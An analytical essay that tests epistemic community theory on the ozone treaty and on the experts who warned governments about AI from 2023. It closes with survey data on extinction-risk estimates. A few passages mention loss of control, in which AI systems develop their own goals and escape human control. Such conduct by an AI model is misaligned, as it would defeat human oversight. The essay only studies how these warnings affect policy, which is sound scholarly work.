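# Did expert warnings about AI move governments? A test of epistemic community theory

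## What epistemic community theory claims and how to test it

Epistemic community theory, which comes from the study of international relations, tries to explain how experts change what governments want and sometimes bring governments to act together. *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas 1992), the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, gave the theory its standard form. Other contributors applied it to whaling, food aid, trade in services and nuclear arms control, and Haas wrote about the ozone layer, which became the theory's best-known success. The theory starts from the idea that governments often do not know what their interests are. When a problem is new and technical, ministers cannot work out what their country should want until someone explains what causes the problem and what would change it. Whoever provides that explanation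 gains some influence over what the ministers decide their country should want.

Since 2023 many researchers have warned governments about artificial intelligence (AI), most famously in a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May of that year. The warnings mainly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The gravest warnings are about loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Epistemic community theory seems well suited to this problem, which is new and technical and which no state can deal with alone. The theory also helps researchers test whether the experts have moved governments, because it breaks "influence" into steps that can be checked one at a time.

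### Who counts as an epistemic community

Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" within it. The members may come from several disciplines, and they need not be natural scientists. They have four things in common:

1. principled beliefs, the shared values that give them a reason to act;
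2. causal beliefs, their shared views about what produces a problem and which actions would change it;
3. shared tests of validity, the standards by which they decide that a claim is established;
4. a common policy enterprise, a set of measures that they jointly work for.

This definition is demanding. It excludes scientists who agree that a danger exists but disagree about its causes, and those who agree about the causes but have no common measures to propose. In *Epistemic Communities*, a survey of later research, Dunlop (2011) reads Haas as treating the causal beliefs and the tests of validity as non-negotiable, since without them a group no longer speaks with authority.

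The definition also separates epistemic communities from other groups that lobby or advise. Members of an interest group may share values and aims without sharing causal beliefs. Haas expects an epistemic community, unlike an interest group, to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermine its causal beliefs. This is hard to test because it requires waiting for such findings. Members of a profession share methods and knowledge but have no agreed values or goals. Economists as a whole are a profession, whereas Keynesian economists who press for a particular set of policies could be an epistemic community. A bureaucratic coalition works largely to protect the missions and budgets of its agencies. Members of an epistemic community may take jobs in those same agencies, but they use the jobs to advance the community's policy. In the whaling case, M. J. Peterson found several of these types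 of group: scientists who studied whales, managers of the whaling industry, and an environmentalist lobby.

Haas is explicit that the theory concerns an epistemic community's political influence, and that the consensus such a community supplies may or may not be true. We can therefore test the theory on AI without first deciding whether the warnings are correct.

### From uncertainty to coordinated policy

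The causal chain begins with uncertainty. For Haas, this arises because a state's success may depend on what other states choose, and because its actions may have consequences that nobody can fully estimate. Officials facing uncertainty tend to carry on as before, and often look for help only after a crisis or shock. A scientific finding that reaches the newspapers can be enough of a shock, in which case the experts have produced it themselves. Haas thinks shocks matter because, for a while afterwards, leaders find it hard to tell who their political allies are or which strategy will keep them in power, and standard procedures may break down.

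Leaders then ask for advice. They need an account of how some physical or social process works and where it is likely to lead, not raw data or guesses about a rival's intentions. Haas quotes the philosopher Jon Elster's observation that decision-makers can at most list the possible outcomes, but can't assign probabilities to them.

The experts then interpret the problem. They explain its causes, show how it connects with other problems, and work out who would gain or lose from each course of action. They also show that some options would not work, which narrows the choice before any politician makes it.

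The theory depends on the next step, in which a government redefines its interests. Experts may tell the government directly where its interests lie, or they may point out features of the problem from which it draws its own conclusion. Haas claims that such advice can change what a government wants, which goes beyond the undisputed point that governments take technical advice on how to get what they want.

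Institutionalisation is the step at which the experts' views are built into agencies, panels and procedures that outlast the initial concern. Members of the community take posts in ministries, regulators and international secretariats, where their way of seeing the problem becomes routine. *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa* (Adler and Haas, 2009), the Spanish edition of their closing essay for the 1992 issue, gives trade in services as an example. Experts persuaded governments to treat services such as banking and telecommunications as a form of trade, which brought them under the main trade agreement of the time, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. If the matter had gone to the United Nations body for trade and development instead, the outcome would probably have been regulation rather than open markets. The experts' role shrank as the talks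 moved on to details, but the framework they had chosen remained in place.

The last link is coordinated policy, which emerges as governments that have accepted the explanation press it on other governments and their positions converge. Adler and Haas also hypothesize that the more influence a community gains in its own country, the more likely that country is to use its power abroad to promote the community's ideas, which implies that experts need the backing of a strong state.

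### Arms control as an example

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the chain in nuclear arms control. No nuclear war had occurred, so leaders could not judge from experience how one might go or how anyone might control it. Their expectations came from theories and abstract models that an American community of experts had developed. The United States government based its negotiations with the Soviet Union on the community's ideas. The ideas spread to Soviet experts, who by Adler and Haas's account formed a community of their own, and both leaderships came to see avoiding nuclear war as a common interest. The result was the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. Neither state adopted the older and more ambitious idea of general disarmament as its aim.

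This case clearly resembles AI, because nobody had lived through the danger and the states that had to agree were rivals. The experts were organised in one country before their ideas spread to the other. They were also less united than the definition might suggest. Adler describes several factions that shared common ground against intellectual and political opponents, so a community can apparently influence policy even when its members disagree about a good deal.

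Cross (2013) notes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that the American government initially selected this community itself. A government may pick advisers whose conclusions it already likes, so it is possible that Washington would have wanted the treaty anyway.

### The limits Haas admits

Haas argues that how far states follow experts depends heavily on the distribution of power between states and on politics within each one. John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement that Britain and America negotiated after the Second World War led Haas to conclude that agreement among experts could prevail only in areas away from the main political struggle. Adler and Haas similarly argue that expert consensus produced the core of the Bretton Woods monetary system, with its fixed exchange rates and its dollar backed by gold, but that political strength settled how deficit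 and creditor countries would share the burden.

Leaders may also use advice to serve goals they already had. They may want a justification for a policy, someone to share the blame if it fails, or a reason to leave the decision to their successors. Dunlop cites the Delors Committee, which European leaders appointed to work out how to achieve a monetary union they had already decided to pursue. Haas answers in part that experts brought in for such reasons sometimes take the policy further than their patrons intended.

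Experts may also have less influence when an issue becomes high politics, meaning a question that heads of government treat as vital to the state. Haas reports that earlier studies of working links between officials of different governments found that the links weakened as an issue gained prominence. Those studies dealt with officials in general, and Haas thinks that shared causal beliefs make an expert network sturdier. The case of arms control supports him, since few issues are higher politics than nuclear weapons. But Ronald Krebs, whom Cross quotes, argues that while experts may dominate decisions on matters such as the consequences of pollution, leaders seldom learn about the basic questions of international politics from them. Experts who convince leaders that AI is a matter of national survival may thereby lose the issue to soldiers and diplomats.

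Finally, experts can agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains. Haas reports that new knowledge led to this consensus in talks on international commodity agreements, and the attempt at coordination collapsed. Even where there are gains, states may respond differently to the same consensus. Haas concedes that earlier work had not explained how reluctant states come to accept a causal account that conflicts with their view of their own interests. That gap matters a great deal for any technology in which a state believes it has a lead to protect.

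Cross collects the conditions that later researchers have added to the theory. Experts have more influence when they shape the terms of the debate early, when they have respected quantitative data, when the issue involves natural rather than social systems, and when the policies they propose fit the norms of existing institutions.

### Cohesion, and the trouble with waiting for a crisis

Cross argues that epistemic communities vary in strength, so researchers should not ask only whether one exists. Cross's central hypothesis is that more cohesive communities have more influence. A researcher can estimate cohesion from how members were selected and trained, how often and how informally they meet, what professional norms they share, and how far they have a common culture. These factors are judged together, so no single one has to be strong.

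Cross's evidence comes largely from European diplomacy. Member states' ambassadors to the European Union receive instructions from their capitals and have strong incentives to bargain hard, yet they tend to persuade their own governments of the benefits of common action. When senior military officials in Brussels receive instructions that contradict an existing consensus, they often send a deputy to read them out. These cases are suggestive, but Cross leaves testing the hypothesis to future research. They also help with the puzzle of Adler's factions, because in Cross's view people who trust one another can disagree on substance and still reach a common position.

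The revision also changes the pattern to look for over time. Cross regards uncertainty as the normal state of international politics. A crisis may make leaders more likely to consult experts, but not necessarily to follow their advice, and a group may have to establish itself beforehand to get a hearing at all. Haas's version implies marked changes after shocks, while Cross's implies slower change that depends on how tightly knit the experts are and may happen without a crisis.

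### How to avoid a circular test

The theory cannot be proved wrong if researchers recognise an epistemic community by its success. They can infer that a community existed wherever states cooperated, and that the experts fell short of being one wherever states did not. Haas comes close to this when he remarks that collaboration between people in different countries who share no material interests would strongly suggest that a community exists. Later research has made the problem worse. Dunlop found 638 works that cite Haas's essay and reports that few of them identify a community by the four criteria. Most use the term for any group of experts who give advice.

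Adler and Haas reply that the 1992 studies specified each community's beliefs independently of its actions and before it became involved in policy. This is the right safeguard against inferring a community's membership from the outcome, but researchers could still choose cases in which the community succeeded. AI is a valuable test partly because nobody could have picked the warnings of 2023 for their known success.

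Haas calls the research procedure he recommends "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher first identifies the community's members, whose names tend to recur on lists of delegates, on background reports and among those who brief diplomats. The researcher then establishes what they believe from early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches and interviews. The next step is what political scientists call process tracing, which tests a causal claim by following the sequence of documents, meetings and decisions between the supposed cause and its effect. The researcher has to find credible alternative outcomes that the experts' influence prevented, and check whether something else explains the decision equally well. For AI, the obvious rival explanations are the interests of companies, public opinion and competition between great powers. Haas also asks researchers to compare countries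 where the community was active with countries where it was not, and to compare the periods before, during and after its activity.

### The ladder of influence

It remains to settle what counts as success. Dunlop argues that international coordination is the wrong standard, since the cases in which experts achieved it are extreme examples of what they can do. More often they help decision-makers to learn, and their effect on policy is indirect. A test that recognised only treaties would miss this. But a test that counted every meeting with a minister would find influence everywhere. A scale avoids both mistakes, and the one used here, the ladder of influence, has six rungs:

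1. access: leaders or officials meet the experts and hear them out;
2. official language: governments adopt the experts' description of the problem in speeches, declarations and strategies;
3. new institutions: governments set up bodies to study the problem or act on it;
4. voluntary commitments: companies or states promise to do something, with no legal penalty if they do not;
5. binding domestic law;
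6. binding international agreement.

The top two rungs are binding action, meaning rules that a company or state must legally follow. The rungs are ordered by how much a government or company commits itself. Events need not follow that order, since a parliament can pass a law without first asking anyone for promises. Giving experts access and changing official language commit a government to little, so they are weak evidence that its interests have changed. A binding rule is better evidence, provided that the record connects it with the experts.

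The ladder measures outcomes, while the causal chain concerns how they come about. For AI, the evidence at each link could point either way.

| Link in the chain | Would support the theory | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty or shock | After an AI incident or a surprising advance, leaders seek out experts they had ignored | Shocks pass, and leaders consult the same people as before or nobody |
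| Demand for advice | Governments ask open questions before they settle on a policy | Governments choose advisers to defend a decision they have already taken |
| Interpretation | Official papers adopt the experts' account of how loss of control could happen, and drop options the experts ruled out | Officials borrow the word "risk" and keep their earlier reasoning |
| Redefined interests | A government accepts a cost it had refused, such as limits on its own leading companies, and gives the experts' reasons | Its position follows from commercial and military aims that it held before the warnings |
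| Institutionalisation | Experts hold posts whose powers and budgets survive a change of government | The new bodies lose staff, remit or access when the alarm fades |
| Coordinated policy | States that began far apart adopt matching rules, and documents link the rules to the experts | States diverge despite the same advice, or agree where no expert community was at work |

Weak action by governments counts against the theory only if the earlier steps in the chain occurred. If the people who warn about AI turn out to share no causal beliefs or tests of validity, the theory does not apply to them. Its conditions are also unmet if no government was uncertain enough to ask for advice. The theory would be damaged if there were a cohesive community and a real shock, and powerful governments asked for an explanation and understood it, but still wanted the same things as before.

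Even then, a defender could appeal to the limits Haas admits and blame the failure on power or high politics, sometimes correctly. But if every failure can be explained this way, no evidence could count against the theory. The explanation should therefore count only where independent evidence supports it, such as minutes, testimony or negotiating records in which officials accept the experts' account of the danger and give strategic rivalry as their reason for holding back.

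## How ozone scientists moved governments

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only thirteen years after two chemists first warned about them. This is the theory's best-known success, and it reached the top rung of the ladder of influence, binding international agreement. It is less clear how much credit the scientists deserve, because the largest manufacturer of the chemicals came to expect profits from substitutes, and American officials calculated that controls would be worth many times their cost.

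### From a chemical theory to an American ban

Ozone in the upper atmosphere shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that do not burn and are barely toxic, so companies used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and foam, and to clean electronics. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air and found that nearly all of the gas ever released was still there.

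In a 1974 paper in *Nature*, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, turning ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Researchers had estimated in 1971 that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

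Besides publishing their research, Molina and Rowland held a press conference with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and called for a boycott and a ban of CFC aerosols (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, 2018). They therefore had both a causal belief and a matching policy from the start. The industry fought back. An executive of DuPont, the American company that made the most CFCs, told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative", and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents.

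American consumers sided with the chemists and soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. SC Johnson, a large maker of household products, gave up CFC propellants in 1975. Two years later Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that might reasonably be expected to harm the ozone layer, and in 1978 the agency banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that American aerosol production fell by nearly 95% as a result. He stresses that skin cancer was easy to imagine and that hardly anyone minded giving up spray cans. Most European governments had the same science but settled for voluntary codes.

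The government's interest then faded, and the scientific case for more controls weakened. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, but lowered its estimate to 2–4% in its reports of 1982 and 1983. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. In 1982 members of the American delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known what they had since learned. This looks like governments following expert advice towards doing less. But Ronald Reagan had also become president, and his administration disliked new regulation, so the government might have lost interest anyway.

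### What the negotiators knew in 1987

In 1983 the United States began to press for an international ban on CFC aerosols. It already had its own ban, so an international one would have required little change at home. The European Community resisted. In March 1985, 34 countries could agree only on the Vienna Convention, a promise to cooperate on research, monitoring and policy. CFCs appeared only in an annex, in a list of many substances that might affect the ozone layer.

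Two months later Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported severe losses of ozone over Antarctica each spring. They measured a 40% fall in the total between 1957 and 1984. Nobody had predicted this. Farman confidently blamed CFCs, but Andersen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the cause, write that this went beyond the evidence. Other scientists thought that natural processes might be responsible. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, conclude that the "ozone hole" was a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one.

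The scientific case for a treaty rested more on computer models. In 1986 a group organised by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization concluded that continued growth in CFC use would lead to large losses of ozone. The models projected ozone levels a century ahead, and their results depended heavily on how fast CFC emissions grew. Projected public health effects were 90% greater if emissions grew by 2.5% a year than if they grew by 1.2%.

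Serious negotiations began in December 1986. The United States proposed to cut CFCs by 95%, while the European Community wanted only a freeze. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to cut their use of five CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998 and, from 1992, to freeze their use of three halons, related chemicals used in fire protection. Developing countries could increase their use up to a limit for ten years before they had to make cuts.

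The signatories knew that CFCs stayed in the atmosphere for a very long time, and they had a detailed account of how chlorine would destroy ozone. But they did not know what had caused the Antarctic hole, or whether the ozone layer had already thinned greatly across the world. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), a chapter by the policy scholar Edward Parson, describes how scientists reached initial answers to both questions only in the year after the Protocol. In October 1987 the Harvard scientist Michael McElroy told the Senate that there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial chlorine was largely responsible for the hole. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty on 14 March 1988. The next day, NASA's Ozone Trends Panel reported that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and that ozone was declining worldwide.

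The treaty came before the 1988 panel's findings. Sunstein lists the panel among the findings that prepared the way for the negotiations, which makes the treaty look like a response to settled science. But Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, described it in Senate testimony as imposing substantial short-term costs to guard against "speculative future dangers" (Benedick, 2005).

Epistemic community theory survives this correction, since it requires experts to agree about causes but not to have proved them.

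### The people Haas credits

*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas's own study of the case, attributes much of the outcome to a transnational community of "atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers". UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's work, shows how well placed its members were:

- At the EPA, they included the administrator, Lee Thomas, and officials in the offices for air programmes and international activities.
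- At the State Department, they were John Negroponte, the assistant secretary responsible for environmental and scientific affairs, and Benedick, Negroponte's deputy.
- NASA employed the atmospheric physicist Robert Watson and, at its Goddard laboratory, Richard Stolarski.
- Mostafa Tolba headed the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which convened the negotiations, and Peter Usher worked on its atmosphere programme.
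- The researchers elsewhere included Molina, Rowland, McElroy, Farman and the meteorologist Paul Crutzen.

Haas argues that these people affected when the rules came and how strict they were. They gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Their methods ranged from persuading individuals to capturing decision-making channels. Above all, they influenced the United States and DuPont, which changed the situation for every other government and company. Haas drew on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, and on files from UNEP and the State Department.

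The evidence on strictness is fairly good. Parson, whom Sunstein quotes, thought the most important factor was that activist American officials took an extreme position and held it through months of opposition at home and abroad. Some of those officials belonged to Haas's community. Without their demand for a 95% cut, it is hard to see why a compromise with governments that wanted a freeze would have settled on a 50% cut.

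I find the membership list more troubling. Thomas and Negroponte were senior decision-makers, so if they count as members, the community influenced the EPA and the State Department almost by definition. To show that experts changed the government's mind, one would need to know what these two believed before they met the scientists. Haas also conducted the interviews between 1988 and 1990, when participants knew the treaty had succeeded and had every reason to remember their own part in it favorably.

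Comparing countries, as Haas recommends, gives a more independent test. British scientists had reported the ozone hole, yet the British government was among the firmest opponents of controls until after Montreal. It listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest CFC producers, and CFC exports earned the country foreign currency. The chart of Haas's community also includes nobody in a British ministry. Either difference could explain why the British and American governments wanted different policies. Chance also played a part, because a small committee with a rotating membership drafted the European Community's positions and could support stricter controls while Britain was not on it.

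*Ozone discourses* (Litfin 1994) gives a central role to "knowledge brokers", the intermediaries who select and present research for politicians. According to *Science backs the politically correct*, India Environment Portal's review of the book, Litfin thinks the outcome depended on a contest between bodies of knowledge in which framing and interpretation were central. The events of 1986 fit this account well. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Anyone who accepted that chlorine should not build up could support a large cut without trusting a forecast of ozone levels a century ahead. The word "hole" also attracted attention that talk of a declining trend would not have.

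Litfin's approach helps explain why Americans and Europeans drew opposite conclusions from the same research. But the officials who framed the problem this way worked for the EPA, and Haas counts the EPA's leaders as members of the epistemic community. The two accounts therefore differ more on why these people succeeded than on who acted.

### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont had commercial reasons to welcome a treaty. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too much capacity and low profits. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the common CFCs and face less competition, but customers would not pay that much while CFCs were available. Only governments could create a market for them, and an international agreement would also bind DuPont's European competitors.

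DuPont's own staff brought the science to its management. In June 1986 Joe Steed, an environmental manager, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist, began a review using models similar to those in the international assessments. They found that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted that production should not increase further, and in September the company publicly supported international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe call this decision the critical moment in the controversy.

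Profit alone does not explain when DuPont gave way. The company had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, when CFCs were already earning poor returns, yet in 1980 it helped organise an industry alliance against further regulation. By 1986 the ozone hole had revived public concern, DuPont's own scientists had confirmed the danger, and Steed believed strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. Profit better explains why DuPont gave way so readily once it expected regulation. It also helps explain why the company wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition when the EPA wanted ten.

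### What the treaty was worth to the United States

DuPont's change of position did not settle the argument within the Reagan administration. The EPA wanted strong controls and the White House budget office was sceptical. In Sunstein's account, a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers resolved the dispute by finding that the deaths from skin cancer that controls would prevent were worth far more than the controls would cost, even on the industry's own estimates. The EPA's figures, which Sunstein takes from the economist Scott Barrett, show how lopsided the comparison was:

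| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Because these estimates are for the Protocol itself, the EPA probably completed them after negotiators had settled its terms. They are based on a projection that more than five million people would die of skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and that halving CFC use would reduce that number to about 200,000. The United States would have gained even by acting alone, so it had no reason to wait for others. Sunstein concludes that the government acted out of self-interest.

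The sociologist Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, replies that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive. He credits a coalition that included atmospheric scientists and officials at the EPA, NASA, the State Department and UNEP, which prevailed despite resistance from the White House. Chance events also helped, such as the election of Greens to the German parliament, after which the European Community softened its opposition. Grundmann relies on Benedick's history of the negotiations, but Sunstein quotes the same book calling the economists' study "a major break". Both could be right if the coalition put strong controls on the agenda and the study helped it overcome the budget office.

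The figures also conflict with Haas's account less than they appear to. The benefits come almost entirely from avoiding illnesses and deaths that atmospheric and medical scientists had projected. Without those projections, economists could have counted only the costs. In this sense, the experts told the United States what its interests were, as the theory predicts.

The result also depended on an ethical choice that atmospheric chemistry could not settle. Economists usually give future benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit a century away counts for less than a hundredth of its value, and many of the deaths in question were even further off. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, reports that officials adopted a principle of neutrality between generations, and that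 any reasonable comparison then overwhelmingly favoured regulation.

In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), Barrett points out that ozone loss was an easy problem because it harmed every country, the damage was large, the substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies making CFCs were the best placed to make their replacements. The treaty's design also mattered. Its members agreed to ban trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, and the threat was credible enough that they never had to carry it out.

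### From halving CFCs to ending them

The Ozone Trends Panel had its main effect on the next round of rules. Later in March 1988, DuPont announced that it would support ending all CFC production. In March 1989, the European Community decided to ban the five CFCs by 2000, and President George H. W. Bush made a similar commitment the next day, provided that safe substitutes were available. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to phase out the five CFCs by 2000. They also extended controls to methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride and created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

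DuPont's managers said they had followed the science. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner accepts that this supports Haas but argues that the panel's report did not require any particular policy. DuPont could have defended the 50% cut as a reasonable precaution, as most companies that used CFCs continued to do. In Falkner's view, DuPont had "technological power" because it directed the search for substitutes and so shaped what governments thought feasible. CFCs provided only about 2% of its revenue, so the company could afford to lead.

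Differences between industries support Falkner. Electronics companies had called the solvent CFC-113 essential, but they soon found other ways to clean circuit boards, and world consumption of it fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners depended on the chemical companies for substitutes and moved much more slowly. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990. The science was the same for both industries, so it can't explain the difference.

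Experts retained a formal role through panels that UNEP set up in 1988 to assess the science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Parson considers these panels central to the treaty's ability to adapt to new knowledge and technical capabilities. The technology panel, which later merged with the economics panel, divided its work among "technical options committees" for uses such as refrigeration, solvents and foam. The committees included engineers from the industries concerned. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) praises the panels for giving governments advice that nobody had edited for political convenience. Andersen helped to run the technology panel, so he is not a neutral judge.

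Barrett argues that the panels worked because they linked expert advice to commercial incentives. Once a panel had identified a workable alternative, governments could phase out the old chemical, and companies that expected this had a reason to look for alternatives. In 1989 the technology panel reported that countries could cut use of the five CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. Falkner replies that the main producers had already committed to ending production, so the panel confirmed what insiders knew. Even so, the public finding meant that governments did not have to rely on the companies' word alone.

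### How much credit the experts keep

Before 1974 no government could have wanted to limit CFCs to protect the ozone layer, because nobody knew that CFCs threatened it. Scientists deserve all the credit for that discovery, but governments can learn about a danger from scientists without an organised community. Haas's argument depends on the stronger claim that the experts changed what a powerful government wanted.

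The American record supports this claim better than any other part of the history. In 1982 members of the American delegation regretted the aerosol ban, but by the 1987 negotiations their government was asking for a 95% cut. Officials whom Haas places in the community promoted that position before anyone had established what caused the ozone hole. DuPont's interests and the low cost of controls help explain why their opponents gave way, but neither had been enough to make the United States demand deep international cuts before scientists raised the alarm in 1985 and 1986. After the Montreal Protocol, the experts share more of the credit with the companies, whose choices largely determined how quickly each use of CFCs ended.

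In 1980 the experts could do little without such help. The National Academy of Sciences was predicting an ozone loss of 16%, several times its later estimates, and the EPA proposed to extend controls beyond aerosols and eventually ban CFCs altogether. The proposal failed because affordable substitutes were not ready for the remaining uses, DuPont was organising the opposition, and the public had lost interest once the spray cans were gone.

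## Whether those who warn about AI form one expert community

Haas could name the members of the ozone community, who agreed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying ozone and that governments should cut CFCs. The people who warn about AI are easy to find because they have signed a series of open letters, but that does not make them a community in Haas's sense. They share a fear of catastrophe, and by 2026 many of them also blamed competition between companies for making it more likely. They agree much less on how AI would cause it, what evidence would settle the question, and what governments should do.

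### Two letters from the spring of 2023

The signatories of the extinction-risk statement of 30 May 2023 endorsed a single sentence, which said that reducing the danger of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", as should work on other threats to whole societies, like nuclear war and pandemics.

The statement made news because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. The heads of three leading developers also signed, namely Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as did professors at Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders did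 not sign. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the page that hosts the text, labels each signatory as one of the "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Altman is in the second group, along with Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. Haas requires recognised expertise in the field, so signatures like Tribe's are evidence of little beyond public support.

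The statement leaves out how AI might cause extinction, how likely that is, when it might happen and what would prevent it, which is most of what a government would need in order to act. The Center kept the text short to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to create "common knowledge" that many experts took them seriously. But the short text also let people sign with different things in mind. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert who signed, soon explained on his blog that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than the word "extinction".

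Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, had published a much more detailed letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter also called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large computing facilities, independent audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. More than 31,000 people, including Bengio, have signed it.

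Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the May statement but not the March letter. The letter would have set their companies' work back by half a year, while the statement required nothing of them. The March signatories also gave very mixed reasons for a pause, from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control of civilisation. They agreed on a policy but not on a single cause of the danger, and the May signatories agreed on neither.

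### Shared values

The people who warn about AI meet Haas's criterion of principled beliefs. Many researchers who don't sign public warnings seem to hold similar values. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of those who answered a question about safety research, 70% thought society should prioritize it more, up from 49% in a similar survey in 2016.

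This is a low bar, since almost everyone opposes extinction. The dispute over values is about which harms should take priority. The March signatories cited research to show that AI poses "profound risks", and the first work on their list was a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two others. The paper argued that such models string words together by probability, without understanding them, and reproduce the prejudices in their training data. All four co-authors rejected the letter within days. They said harm comes from the people and companies that deploy automated systems, and that talk of powerful digital minds distracts from exploited workers and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Bender was still making much the same case in a 2025 book with the sociologist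 Alex Hanna.

Bengio, who spent years working on the immediate harms of AI, told the journalist Garrison Lovely that the choice between AI ethics and AI safety is false. Most researchers seem to agree that both matter, but their priorities are closer to Gebru's. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh.

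### Rival accounts of the cause

Agreeing that a danger deserves priority is much weaker than agreeing on what causes it. Officials could use the chlorine theory to decide which gases to cut and to estimate how much ozone each cut would save. The belief that AI might cause extinction gives no such guidance, because the remedy depends on the cause. If AI systems might develop goals of their own and escape control, governments should stop companies from training stronger ones until someone can make them safe. If terrorists might use AI to design a virus, who has access to the models matters more. And if a dictator might use obedient AI to hold power permanently, putting AI development under state control could increase the danger.

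Surveys mostly measure how worried experts are, not which of these accounts they believe. About 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Most groups responded at similar rates, which somewhat eases concern about bias, though people with strong views may still have been more likely to answer. Each participant received one of three questions about extinction. Grace and colleagues also report a 2022 forecasting tournament that included "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* has the most recent figures, from 59 people who attended a conference on existential risk and agreed to share their answers.

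| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | Middle 90% of answers: 0–70% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 51% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% of respondents gave at least 10% |
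| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Confidence interval for the median: 0.10–0.75% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | Confidence interval for the median: 0.49–10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | Range: 5–95% |

In the 2023 answers, the median probability of extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI in general. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but experts working from a common model would be unlikely to produce this result.

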